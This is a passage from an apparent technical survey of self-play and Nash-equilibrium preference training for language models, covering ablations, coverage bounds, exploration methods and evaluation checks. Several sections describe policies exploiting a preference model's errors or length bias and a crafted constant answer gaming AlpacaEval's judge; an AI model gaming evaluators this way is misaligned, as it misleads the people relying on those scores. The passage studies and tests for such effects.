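| Mistral, against GPT-4o | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% |
| Mistral, against GPT-4-0613 | 18.4% | 33.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 41.8% |

With DNO, the small Llama outperformed the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but Mistral still trailed the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. DPO on UltraFeedback's existing responses reached 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral against GPT-4o, so the new procedure improved the models far more than training on a fixed dataset did. These figures are not comparable with the public leaderboard, which uses a different judge and opponent. The gains may also be inflated because GPT-4o was the teacher, rater, opponent and judge, as the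 next section discusses.

The rater does not have to be a proprietary model. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the responses, the small Llama reached 40.1% against GPT-4o, keeping 62% of the original gain. With Mistral Large 2 as the rater, Mistral reached 16.3% and kept 82% of the gain. Against GPT-4-0613, Llama kept only 45% of its gain, while Mistral did as well as it had with GPT-4o's ratings. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model supplied the teacher's answers in these runs, so the results support replacing the rater but not necessarily the teacher.

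### Teacher answers, old pairs and pair rules

Tsai and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the procedure, in a separate set of Llama runs. All figures are against GPT-4o after three rounds:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
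| Only pairs the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Without teacher answers, Llama gained 5.3 points over its starting score instead of 12.2. More than half of DNO's gain in this setting may therefore come from imitating a stronger model rather than from self-play.

SPIN, an earlier self-play method by Chen and colleagues, always labels the teacher's answer the winner. This mislabels any pair in which the model's response is better, and such pairs become more common as training proceeds. In the first round, GPT-4o gave Llama's responses an average score of 3.28 and its own answers 4.86. By the third, Llama's average was 0.26 points higher than GPT-4o's. The stricter rule in the fourth row avoids wrong labels by dropping the pairs that the teacher's answer does not win, but the model then never learns from its own best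 responses. Rosset and colleagues had found the same order in their experiments, with 16.2% for the SPIN rule, 21.6% for the stricter rule and 22.6% for the full procedure.

The comparison in the last row is less well controlled than it appears, because the model trained without old pairs first went through supervised fine-tuning. A model with the same starting point that reused old pairs scored 44.9%, so the drop is 9.9 points. The raw win rate also fell, from 45.1% to 41.6%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model no longer trained on old pairs returns to behaviour that earlier rounds had discouraged, but they did not examine its responses to check.

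Apart from that comparison, the raw win rates barely support the full procedure. They differ by at most 3.4 points across the table, and the SPIN rule has the highest. The full procedure leads only on length-adjusted win rates, even though its responses are the longest, and Tsai and colleagues have not checked that the adjustment works for responses this long.

### Sample count and margin

Varying the number of samples and the minimum rating margin had little effect, although it changed the amount of data enormously:

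| Setting | Pairs selected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample per prompt | 6,733 | 44.9% |
| 3 samples | 28,346 | 46.0% |
| 5 samples | 68,524 | 43.9% |
| 7 samples | 68,819 | 44.2% |
| Margin of 1 point | 148,764 | 36.6% |
| Margin of 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% |
| Margin of 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% |
| Margin of 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% |
| Margin of 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% |

Using one sample plus the teacher's answer worked as well as using five samples, with a tenth as many pairs. A developer with a good teacher may therefore not need many samples per prompt. The experiment does not show this for self-play without a teacher, where one sample would leave nothing to compare it with.

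The theory behind the large-margin rule predicts better results with larger margins, but the win rates show no clear trend. This is weak evidence against the rule, because a larger margin also leaves fewer pairs and so fewer updates. DPO also initially gives every pair the same weight, whatever its rating gap, because all log-ratios are zero when a round starts. Varying DPO's coefficient at a fixed margin would test the theory directly, but Tsai and colleagues only propose this test and did not run it.

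The margin-five run scored 6.4 points above the starting model, which is surprising given how little training it had. At 32 pairs per update, its 1,815 pairs make only 57 updates, while the published schedule takes 100 updates to raise the learning rate to its full value. If so little training accounts for most of the gain in this series, the benchmark is poorly suited to comparing pair-selection rules.

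Rosset and colleagues compared DPO with and without filtering on existing UltraFeedback pairs. Training on the 42,000 pairs with a clear margin gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Run-to-run differences are a bigger obstacle. Three of Tsai and colleagues' Llama runs used five samples, a margin of two points and teacher answers, but scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The lowest score came from the margin series, which had its own training scripts and a limit of 2,000 updates per round. This 7.6-point range is about as large as the drops they measured after removing parts of the procedure. They trained each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much of any drop the change itself caused. The best-supported finding is the order of the pair rules, which was consistent across two research groups, while the precise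 size of each effect is the least certain.

### What the data cost

A full run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, with roughly one call per prompt for the teacher's answer and another for the ratings. Rating six responses together takes one call per prompt, whereas comparing every pair would take 15. But GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores when rating them together, and Tsai and colleagues had to discard those prompts. They also always placed the teacher's answer last, so any position bias affected that answer systematically.

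In each round, generating responses took three to four hours on four A100 GPUs, rating them took about two hours, and training took six to eight hours. The whole run lasted 35 to 45 hours. Rosset and colleagues also note that a mistake in one round's ratings carries over into all later rounds and can only be fixed by going back and repeating them.

Running the rounds in sequence still seems worthwhile. Rosset and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from a three-round run and trained the starting model on them in a single pass. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate was 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for the original run. Both runs used the same pairs, but in the single pass most of them no longer came from the policy being trained.

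### Coverage

A policy cannot learn that it loses to a response that never appears in its training data. Suppose a policy gives A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%. C beats A 60% of the time and has the highest win rate against the policy, 57%, but five samples include C only 0.5% of the time. Nearly all the data show A beating B, so training moves the policy towards always giving A.

The usual theoretical safeguard is a coverage condition. For a single round of DNO with N training pairs, Rosset and colleagues prove that the average squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact update is at most a constant times

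C_t R² log(|Π|/δ) / N.

Here |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, R limits the size of the log-ratios, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C_t is the coverage coefficient (also called the concentrability coefficient). It is the model's mean squared error in ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') on pairs drawn from the exact and learned new policies, divided by the same error on the training pairs. A large C_t means that the model fits its training data well but makes large errors on responses it will soon give.

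Sampling from the current policy easily satisfies this condition if steps are small. An exact round can make a response at most e^(η/2) times as likely, so C_t is at most about e^η when the learned policy is close to the exact update. This bound is about 2.7 for η = 1. For η = 29, the smallest step implied by the large-margin shortcut, it is about 4 × 10¹², which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

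Even a small C_t would not solve the problem with C. The exact update with η = 1 raises C's probability by about 7%, from 0.1% to 0.107%. Missing that increase changes the total variation distance by only 0.00007. Ruling out an error that small with this bound would take over 200 million pairs, even if every other factor were 1. But if training misses the increase in every round, C never becomes common enough to matter.

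In real training, unlike in this example, a network can learn from other prompts that answers like C tend to win. A teacher can also supply C directly, which may help explain why removing the teacher's answers hurt DNO. But a teacher adds only one response per prompt, and it may miss the same kinds of answers as the policy.

### When self-play never finds the better response

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* turns this problem into a formal counterexample for INPO, the method that learns from single comparisons. The counterexample has three responses, X, Y and Z. X always beats Y, Y always beats Z, and X and Z tie. The reference policy almost always gives Y, and gives X and Z each with probability e^(−1/(4τ)), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty.

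As long as both responses in every pair are Y, the log-ratios in INPO's loss cancel. The loss is then the same for every policy, so training does not move the policy away from the reference. With τ = 0.01, X has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, and even after sampling 180 million pairs, there would be a 99% chance that INPO had never sampled X or Z. The regularised equilibrium, by contrast, produces X 78% of the time, Z 21% and Y 1%.

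The number of samples needed grows exponentially as τ shrinks because the example makes X rarer at the same time. The weak penalty allows the equilibrium to depend on X even though the reference policy almost never gives that response, but it does not itself make X rare.

### Searching for informative opponents

An earlier method, XPO, handles rare responses under the Bradley–Terry model by adding a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. This pushes the model to try others. In a preference game, the learner has to find good responses and also the opponents that beat its current policy.

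The 2026 paper therefore proposes ENPO, which trains a second policy, the explorer, to generate opposing responses. Each round works as follows:

1. Pair responses from an earlier policy with responses from the explorer, and add them to the pairs from all previous rounds.
2. Estimate each response's win rate against the current policy.
3. Fit the new policy to the differences in win rates, with an extra term that rewards it for keeping the current policy's own responses likely.
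4. Choose a new explorer whose responses would best expose what the data leave undecided.

In step 4, the algorithm looks for a policy that agrees with the new one on the collected pairs but assigns very different probabilities to the explorer's responses. In the counterexample, an explorer that gives X would qualify, since pairs containing only Y give no information about X. The extra term in step 3 has the opposite sign to XPO's. It keeps the learner stable, while the explorer does the exploration.

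The paper measures success by regret in the regularised game. Over T rounds, ENPO's regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors and a coefficient for how hard the game is to explore. The regret grows polynomially in 1/τ, not exponentially. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains the exact updates, except very close to equilibrium.

This result describes scaling and does not give a practical number of rounds or comparisons. With τ = 0.01 and the counterexample's limit on log-ratios, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.05 only after more than 10¹⁵ rounds, and the number of comparisons per round grows as the cube of the round number.

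A second algorithm, BENPO, adds an explicit exploration bonus. It keeps a set of candidate preference functions and gives a pair of responses a high bonus if two candidates agree on past comparisons but disagree about that pair. In each round it solves the regularised game for the best-fitting candidate, samples a response from the solution and compares it with the response that has the highest bonus. The paper's main theorem bounds the sum of the duality gaps over all rounds by a constant times

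d log(T|𝒫|/δ) / τ,

where |𝒫| is the number of candidates and d measures how often a new pair can still be informative. The appendix gives the same bound with a further factor of log T. Either version grows far more slowly than √T, but BENPO has to fit a preference model, solve a game and search all possible responses in every round. No one can do the last of these for a language model.

### Exploration in language-model training

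DENPO, the version for language models, replaces ENPO's search with another DPO step. It labels each existing pair so that the winner is the response whose probability rose more in the latest update. The explorer then trains on these labels, so it exaggerates the learner's latest change.

This takes much less compute than ENPO's search but no longer looks for unseen responses. In the counterexample, DENPO would also start with pairs containing only Y. The explorer's loss would be constant, and the stabilising term would make Y even more likely.

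The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 prompts each, with three training runs per setting. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 under GPT-4-Turbo, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Step size η | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 45.8% ± 0.5 | 44.3% ± 0.8 |
| 267 | 44.2% ± 1.8 | 45.5% ± 0.9 |
| 533 | 39.6% ± 1.8 | 47.5% ± 2.1 |
| 1,067 | 26.8% ± 1.6 | 47.9% ± 1.5 |

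The starting model scored 28.6% and XPO 40.8%. DENPO tolerates large steps that ruin INPO, but INPO scores slightly higher at the smallest step. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 2.1 points here and by 4.3 on Arena-Hard. This suggests that the stabilising term accounts for much of DENPO's advantage, but DENPO also adds the explorer, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The feedback came from a single-score reward model, so the experiments did not test cyclic preferences.

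DENPO also needs more computation, about 2.0 hours per round on eight H100 GPUs compared with 0.9 for INPO. To allow for this, the researchers continued one INPO run to six rounds, which took nearly as much computation as three rounds of DENPO. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DENPO scored 57.9%. INPO's best checkpoint scored 54.0%, but its score had fallen to 45.6% by the sixth round.

An outside source is still the more direct way to get responses that the policy almost never gives. A developer can collect answers from several other models, or sample the current one at a higher temperature, and measure each answer's win rate against the current policy. If an answer wins clearly more than half the time, the policy has yet to learn from it, and the developer can add it to the next round's pairs.

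## Checking whether a trained model has improved

A higher win rate after training can have several causes, so a developer needs separate tests for three questions:

1. Is the policy close to the equilibrium of the game that the learned preference model defines?
2. Does the preference model agree with people about the responses the policy now gives?
3. Are the policy's answers more useful to people than the old model's?

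A policy can reach equilibrium without becoming more useful. For example, if the preference model rates padded answers above concise ones, an exact equilibrium policy will pad its answers. A model can also become much more useful while some opposing policy still beats it easily.

### Comparing every checkpoint with every other

To find out whether training has gone round in a cycle, a developer can save checkpoints at regular intervals and have the preference model compare every pair on prompts that training did not use. The table does this for four policies from the multiplicative-weights run in the running example. Each cell is the win rate of the policy in the row against the policy in the column:

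| | Policy 1 | Policy 21 | Policy 41 | Policy 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 53% |
| Policy 21 | 53% | 50% | 47% | 51% |
| Policy 41 | 48% | 53% | 50% | 46% |
| Policy 61 | 47% | 49% | 54% | 50% |

A developer who compared each policy only with the one before it in the table would see three wins, of 53%, 53% and 54%, but the full matrix shows that policy 1 beats both policy 41 and policy 61. Two of the four triples are cycles. In one, policy 21 beats policy 1, policy 41 beats policy 21, and policy 1 beats policy 41.

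Policy 1 beats policy 41 only 51.6% of the time, and a margin this small takes a lot of data to detect. With one verdict on each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.6-point margin above 50%. Reducing the standard error to half the margin takes about 4,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry simulation described for individual responses can also estimate how many cycles noise alone would produce among the checkpoints.

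Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs. Scoring all 190 pairs on 805 prompts, with each pair of responses judged in both orders, takes about 306,000 judgements, which is practical with a small preference model but expensive with a proprietary one. The developer should sample responses at the temperature planned for deployment, since a lower temperature can turn a mixed policy into one that always gives the same answer.

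The same matrix puts a lower limit on each checkpoint's duality gap. If any opponent beats a policy with probability w, the gap is at least 2w − 1. Zhou and colleagues published a matrix of this kind for the two best checkpoints of each method in their EGPO experiment, with the training preference model as the judge. The table shows one checkpoint per method, and the last column follows from their win rates:

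| Checkpoint | Strongest opponent in the matrix | Duality gap is at least |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO, epoch 8 | None above 50% | 0 |
| Nash-MD, epoch 10 | EGPO, 55.4% | 0.11 |
| Regularised mirror descent, epoch 6 | EGPO, 57.4% | 0.15 |
| MPO, epoch 7 | EGPO, 52.1% | 0.04 |
| Nash-MD-PG, epoch 4 | EGPO, 73.8% | 0.48 |

The methods do not form a cycle, because EGPO beats MPO, MPO beats Nash-MD, and so on down to the reference policy. But the matrix omits comparisons between checkpoints of the same method, which are needed to show whether a training run cycled. The limit of zero for EGPO means only that none of the other methods produced a policy that beats it.

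Comparisons collected from real users rarely cover every pair evenly, which can bias a simple average. To address this for AI agents in general, Ma and colleagues train one model to predict the outcome of a comparison and another to predict which comparisons take place. They combine the two so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimated equilibrium.

### Training an opponent against the final model

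Training an opponent specifically to beat the policy gives a better lower bound on the policy's exploitability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines exploitability as how much a policy loses, compared with equilibrium play, when the opponent makes the best reply. In the preference game, this is the best opponent's win rate minus one half, or half the duality gap.

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy π and stop updating it.
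2. Train a second model to maximise its win rate against responses sampled from π, without a KL penalty.
3. Generate fresh responses from both models on new prompts, and measure the second model's win rate w.
4. Report 2w − 1 as a lower limit on the duality gap, with a margin for sampling error.

Step 2 is easier than self-play because the opponent is fixed. Each response y then has a single score, P(y≻π), which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise even if the preferences are cyclic.

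Suppose the frozen policy always gives A, and the second model learns to give C 80% of the time and A otherwise. The second model wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58% of comparisons, so the gap is at least 0.16. The true gap is 0.2, and the bound is lower because the second model isn't fully trained. If the 58% comes from 2,000 independent verdicts, the lower limit on the gap at 95% confidence is 0.12.

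An opponent's failure to beat the policy is weak evidence that the policy is hard to beat, because the opponent's training may have gone badly. To check the training method, the developer can use it to train another opponent against an early checkpoint known to be beatable. It also helps to train opponents from several different starting models, since one that starts as a copy of the policy may never try responses that the policy doesn't produce.

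For a policy trained towards the regularised equilibrium, the payoff in this test should include both players' KL penalties. Without them, even the exact regularised equilibrium can fail the test. In the running example with τ = 0.1, "always A" beats that equilibrium 51.7% of the time.

Another version of this check uses less compute because it needs no training. There is always a best opponent that gives a single response to each prompt, a fact that Hosseini and colleagues also use to prove their bounds. A developer can therefore collect candidate responses from several models, estimate each one's win rate against π, and keep the response with the highest win rate for each prompt.

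The developer then needs to measure the winning candidates again on fresh samples from π. If all 64 candidates for a prompt truly win half the time, and the developer judges each one against 10 responses, the best will appear to win about 85% of the time by luck.

For language models, researchers usually report win rates against other trained models instead. Zhou and colleagues, for example, plot the duality gap only for simulated games small enough to calculate it exactly. Wu and colleagues, who introduced MNPO, define an approximate equilibrium as a policy whose duality gap is at most a small ε, but their benchmark scores do not estimate that gap.

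### Why one fixed opponent is not enough

Most published results are win rates against a single opponent, such as GPT-4-Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. Such a win rate can rise as a policy moves away from equilibrium. In the running example, switching from the equilibrium mixture to "always A" raises a policy's win rate against "always B" from 50% to 90%, but also increases its duality gap from 0 to 0.2.

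Something similar may have happened in the COMAL experiment. Liu and colleagues found that the best checkpoint of INPO with η = 100 beat the starting model 77.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for COMAL. COMAL nevertheless won 55.2% of its direct comparisons with that checkpoint. The 2.5-point difference against the starting model could be chance, but the direct result is about three standard errors from a tie. To follow progress during training, Liu and colleagues used the average win rate against the best checkpoints of seven methods, which is harder to raise by exploiting one opponent's weaknesses.

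A fixed-opponent score doesn't answer the other two questions either. If the preference model used in training is also the judge, any error it makes in training also inflates the score. An independent automated judge won't repeat exactly those errors, but its preferences may not match what people find useful.

### When training exploits the preference model

Even unbiased errors in a preference model become a problem once a policy trains on them. Suppose the learned win rate of a response against π_t is its true win rate r plus an error e, and the errors are unrelated to r. For a small step η, the new policy appears to beat the old one by about

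η × (variance of r + variance of e),

measured from one half. Its true advantage is only η × (variance of r). Training favours responses that the preference model overrates just as strongly as those that are really better.

If the standard deviation is 0.10 for true win rates and 0.05 for the preference model's errors, 80% of the apparent gain is real. After several rounds, most responses may be similar in quality. If the standard deviation of true win rates falls to 0.03 and that of the errors stays at 0.05, only 26% of the apparent gain is real. The preference model still scores every round as a win, so this decline can't be detected from the training score.

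When Wu and colleagues tested SPPO, they had PairRM, the preference model used in training, compare all their Mistral models with one another. Within each method, newer models beat older ones. SPPO beat iterated IPO in the first two rounds and lost to it in the third. But when GPT-4-Turbo judged the third-round models on AlpacaEval 2.0, IPO's length-controlled win rate was 20.1%, compared with SPPO's 28.5%.

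Response length is a likely reason. IPO's average response grew from 1,693 characters in the first round to 2,760 in the third, while SPPO's grew from 1,855 to 2,163. Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers.

Their explanation is plausible, but the tests differed in both judge and opponent. PairRM compared IPO directly with SPPO, whereas GPT-4-Turbo compared each of them with GPT-4-Turbo's own answers. If preferences are non-transitive, IPO could beat SPPO and still do worse than SPPO against a third model, even under the same judge. Having GPT-4-Turbo compare IPO directly with SPPO would have removed this doubt.

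PairRM was also used to choose each method's settings, by win rate on held-out prompts. Such prompts can reveal whether a model has merely memorised its training prompts, but a model that exploits PairRM's errors can still score well on them, because PairRM makes the same kinds of error on new prompts.

One check that takes little compute is to see whether selecting responses with the preference model still improves results. In Wu and colleagues' test with 16 responses per prompt, described earlier, selection with PairRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points for the starting Mistral model and by 3.9, 4.3 and 3.6 points after SPPO's first, second and third rounds, so selection may have become slightly less useful. A gain near zero would suggest that the policy had already learned what it could from the preference model, and a loss would suggest that further training was harmful.

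The more direct test is to have people compare responses from the newest and oldest policies without knowing which is which. The developer then checks their choices against the preference model's predictions. If the model predicts a 70% win rate for the new policy and people choose it 55% of the time, the model overstates the win rate by 15 percentage points. The annotators need to see responses from the latest round, because a preference model can be accurate on its original test data but wrong about responses that training has since made common.

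### Responses that grow longer

The DNO re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues shows how far length can drift when nothing in the ratings controls it. The table gives the average number of characters per response on AlpacaEval:

| Model and rater | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |
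| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large 2 | 1,375 | 8,264 | 5,365 | 7,699 |

When GPT-4o was the rater, Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. Between the second and third rounds they grew by 40%, while the raw win rate fell from 40.2% to 37.9% against GPT-4-0613 but kept rising against GPT-4o.

Average length alone doesn't show how a model's responses have changed. The final Llama model's median response was 2,796 characters, about 1,000 below the mean, and roughly 5% of its responses reached or nearly reached the generation limit of 4,096 tokens. A small share of very long responses therefore accounts for part of the increase in average length.

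Length-controlled win rates rely on a statistical model of how length affects the judge's choices, which Tsai and colleagues did not validate for responses this long. They also warn against relying on the standard error that AlpacaEval prints for the adjusted score, which was at most 0.26 points in their runs. This error describes the fit of the statistical model and leaves out the variation from sampling prompts, which is nearly 2 points for the raw win rate.

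A developer can test the effect of length more directly by giving both models the same word limit, or by comparing only responses of similar length. Either restriction may leave out prompts that need a longer answer, so the developer should report results with and without the restriction.

### When the teacher is also the judge

In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o was the teacher, rater, opponent and judge. In each round, GPT-4o's answer was the winner in between 23% and 67% of the new training pairs. A model can score well on such a test by learning to write like GPT-4o, even if its answers are no better.

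Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained separate copies of a small model on each set. The three large models then judged the copies against one another.

The leakage score for two teachers is based on how much better each student does under its own teacher. For each student, the difference between its win rate under its own teacher and its average win rate under both teachers is divided by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the score is 24%, which corresponds to 12 percentage points above the average of 50%.

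For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores depended on how the student had learned and how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| How the student learned | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | The teacher itself | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | An older series in the same family | 2.8% |
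| DPO on the teacher's preferences | The teacher itself | 5.2% |

The effect also varies between teachers. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero for both types of student they tried.

Tsai and colleagues cite about 24% as a caveat to their own results. DNO with teacher answers falls between the first and last rows, because it uses the DPO loss but often marks GPT-4o's text as the winner. In Li and colleagues' DPO test, the student wrote both responses in each pair and the teacher only chose between them. Self-play without teacher answers is closer to that test, so its leakage is probably nearer to 5%.

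The judges could not reliably identify their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained for the task attributed 82% of responses to the correct student. Style seems to be an important clue, since the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style. Telling the judge about the problem did not help. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions.

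The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that supplied neither answers nor ratings for training. Changing only the opponent isn't enough. Tsai and colleagues also tested against the older GPT-4-0613, but they still used GPT-4o as the judge.

### Is the model more useful?

An automated benchmark can give a high score to a useless model. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and colleagues, in which a program that returned the same specially crafted text to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, far above the scores of the SPPO and DNO models. The result shows that the judge has weaknesses that a high score cannot rule out, but it does not mean that the SPPO and DNO models exploited the benchmark. As a control, a developer can run a constant answer through the same evaluation and distrust the judge if that answer wins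 more than occasionally.

Overlap between training and test prompts can also inflate scores. Tsai and colleagues searched for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions in their UltraFeedback data and found 13. That is too few to explain their gains, but the search would have missed reworded copies.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, provide evidence that does not depend on a judge's taste. They can also reveal losses that a preference benchmark misses. For example, SPPO raised Llama's win rate but slightly lowered its score on school mathematics. For open-ended requests, the best evidence is a blind comparison by people who bring their own tasks. If the true win rate is 55%, about 800 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that it is above 50%.

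Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the SPPO paper that human evaluation remains the standard, but they used GPT-4 instead because it is cheaper to scale and easier to reproduce. Tsai and colleagues also report no human study. Both Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues judged their language models with the same preference models that had guided training, so the second and third questions remain open.

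### What these experiments did not test

Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test the handling of intransitive preferences, which is the main reason for using a general preference function. They also state that they did not test the average policy, to which DNO's convergence guarantee applies. Their evaluation used a temperature of 0.001, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it could not have shown whether a policy mixed its responses in the right proportions.

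None of the language-model experiments in SPPO, COMAL and EGPO compared equilibrium training with reward-based training on preference data known to contain cycles. COMAL also tested update rules on a three-response game with a known cycle, but the rules adjusted three probabilities directly, without a neural network.

A language-model version of that test would be fairly easy to build. The developer could score each response on three qualities, such as brevity, detail and simplicity, and prefer whichever response is better on at least two. These preferences can form cycles for the same reason that Ana, Bob and Carla's do. Because the judge would be a known rule, its errors could not explain the result. The developer could then train an opponent against each model to see which method left the smaller duality gap.

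Model size also limits the evidence, because the largest language models trained in the SPPO, COMAL, EGPO and DNO re-implementation papers have about 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues chose a 1.5-billion-parameter model partly because their runs lasted up to 42 iterations, each taking about five hours on eight GPUs. Results at this size do not show whether the methods would improve a frontier model, which starts with fewer obvious faults for a preference model to correct.

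### Symptoms, causes and tests

Several of these problems can occur together, so one positive test does not rule out the others.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint beats the last, but an old one beats the newest | Cycling | Compare all checkpoints and count cyclic triples against a simulated baseline |
| The policy beats every checkpoint but loses to a newly trained opponent | Responses missing from the training data | Measure the win rates of the opponent's responses and add the winners to the next round |
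| The win rate against the reference rises, but other models beat the policy | Overfitting to one opponent | Use a varied pool of opponents and report the worst result |
| The training preference model reports gains that another judge does not | Exploitation of the preference model's errors | Have people compare the newest responses with old ones |
| Responses grow in every round | A bias towards length in the ratings | Compare the models under the same word limit |
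| The gain shrinks when the judge comes from another model family | Preference leakage | Repeat the evaluation with a judge unrelated to the teacher and rater |
| Benchmark scores rise, but checkable tasks and human comparisons show no gain | Exploitation of the benchmark | Submit a constant answer as a control and use new prompts |
| The policy does well in training but worse once deployed | A different sampling temperature | Repeat the win-rate matrix at the deployment temperature |
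| A small lead disappears when training is repeated | Chance variation between runs | Train each method several times with different random seeds |
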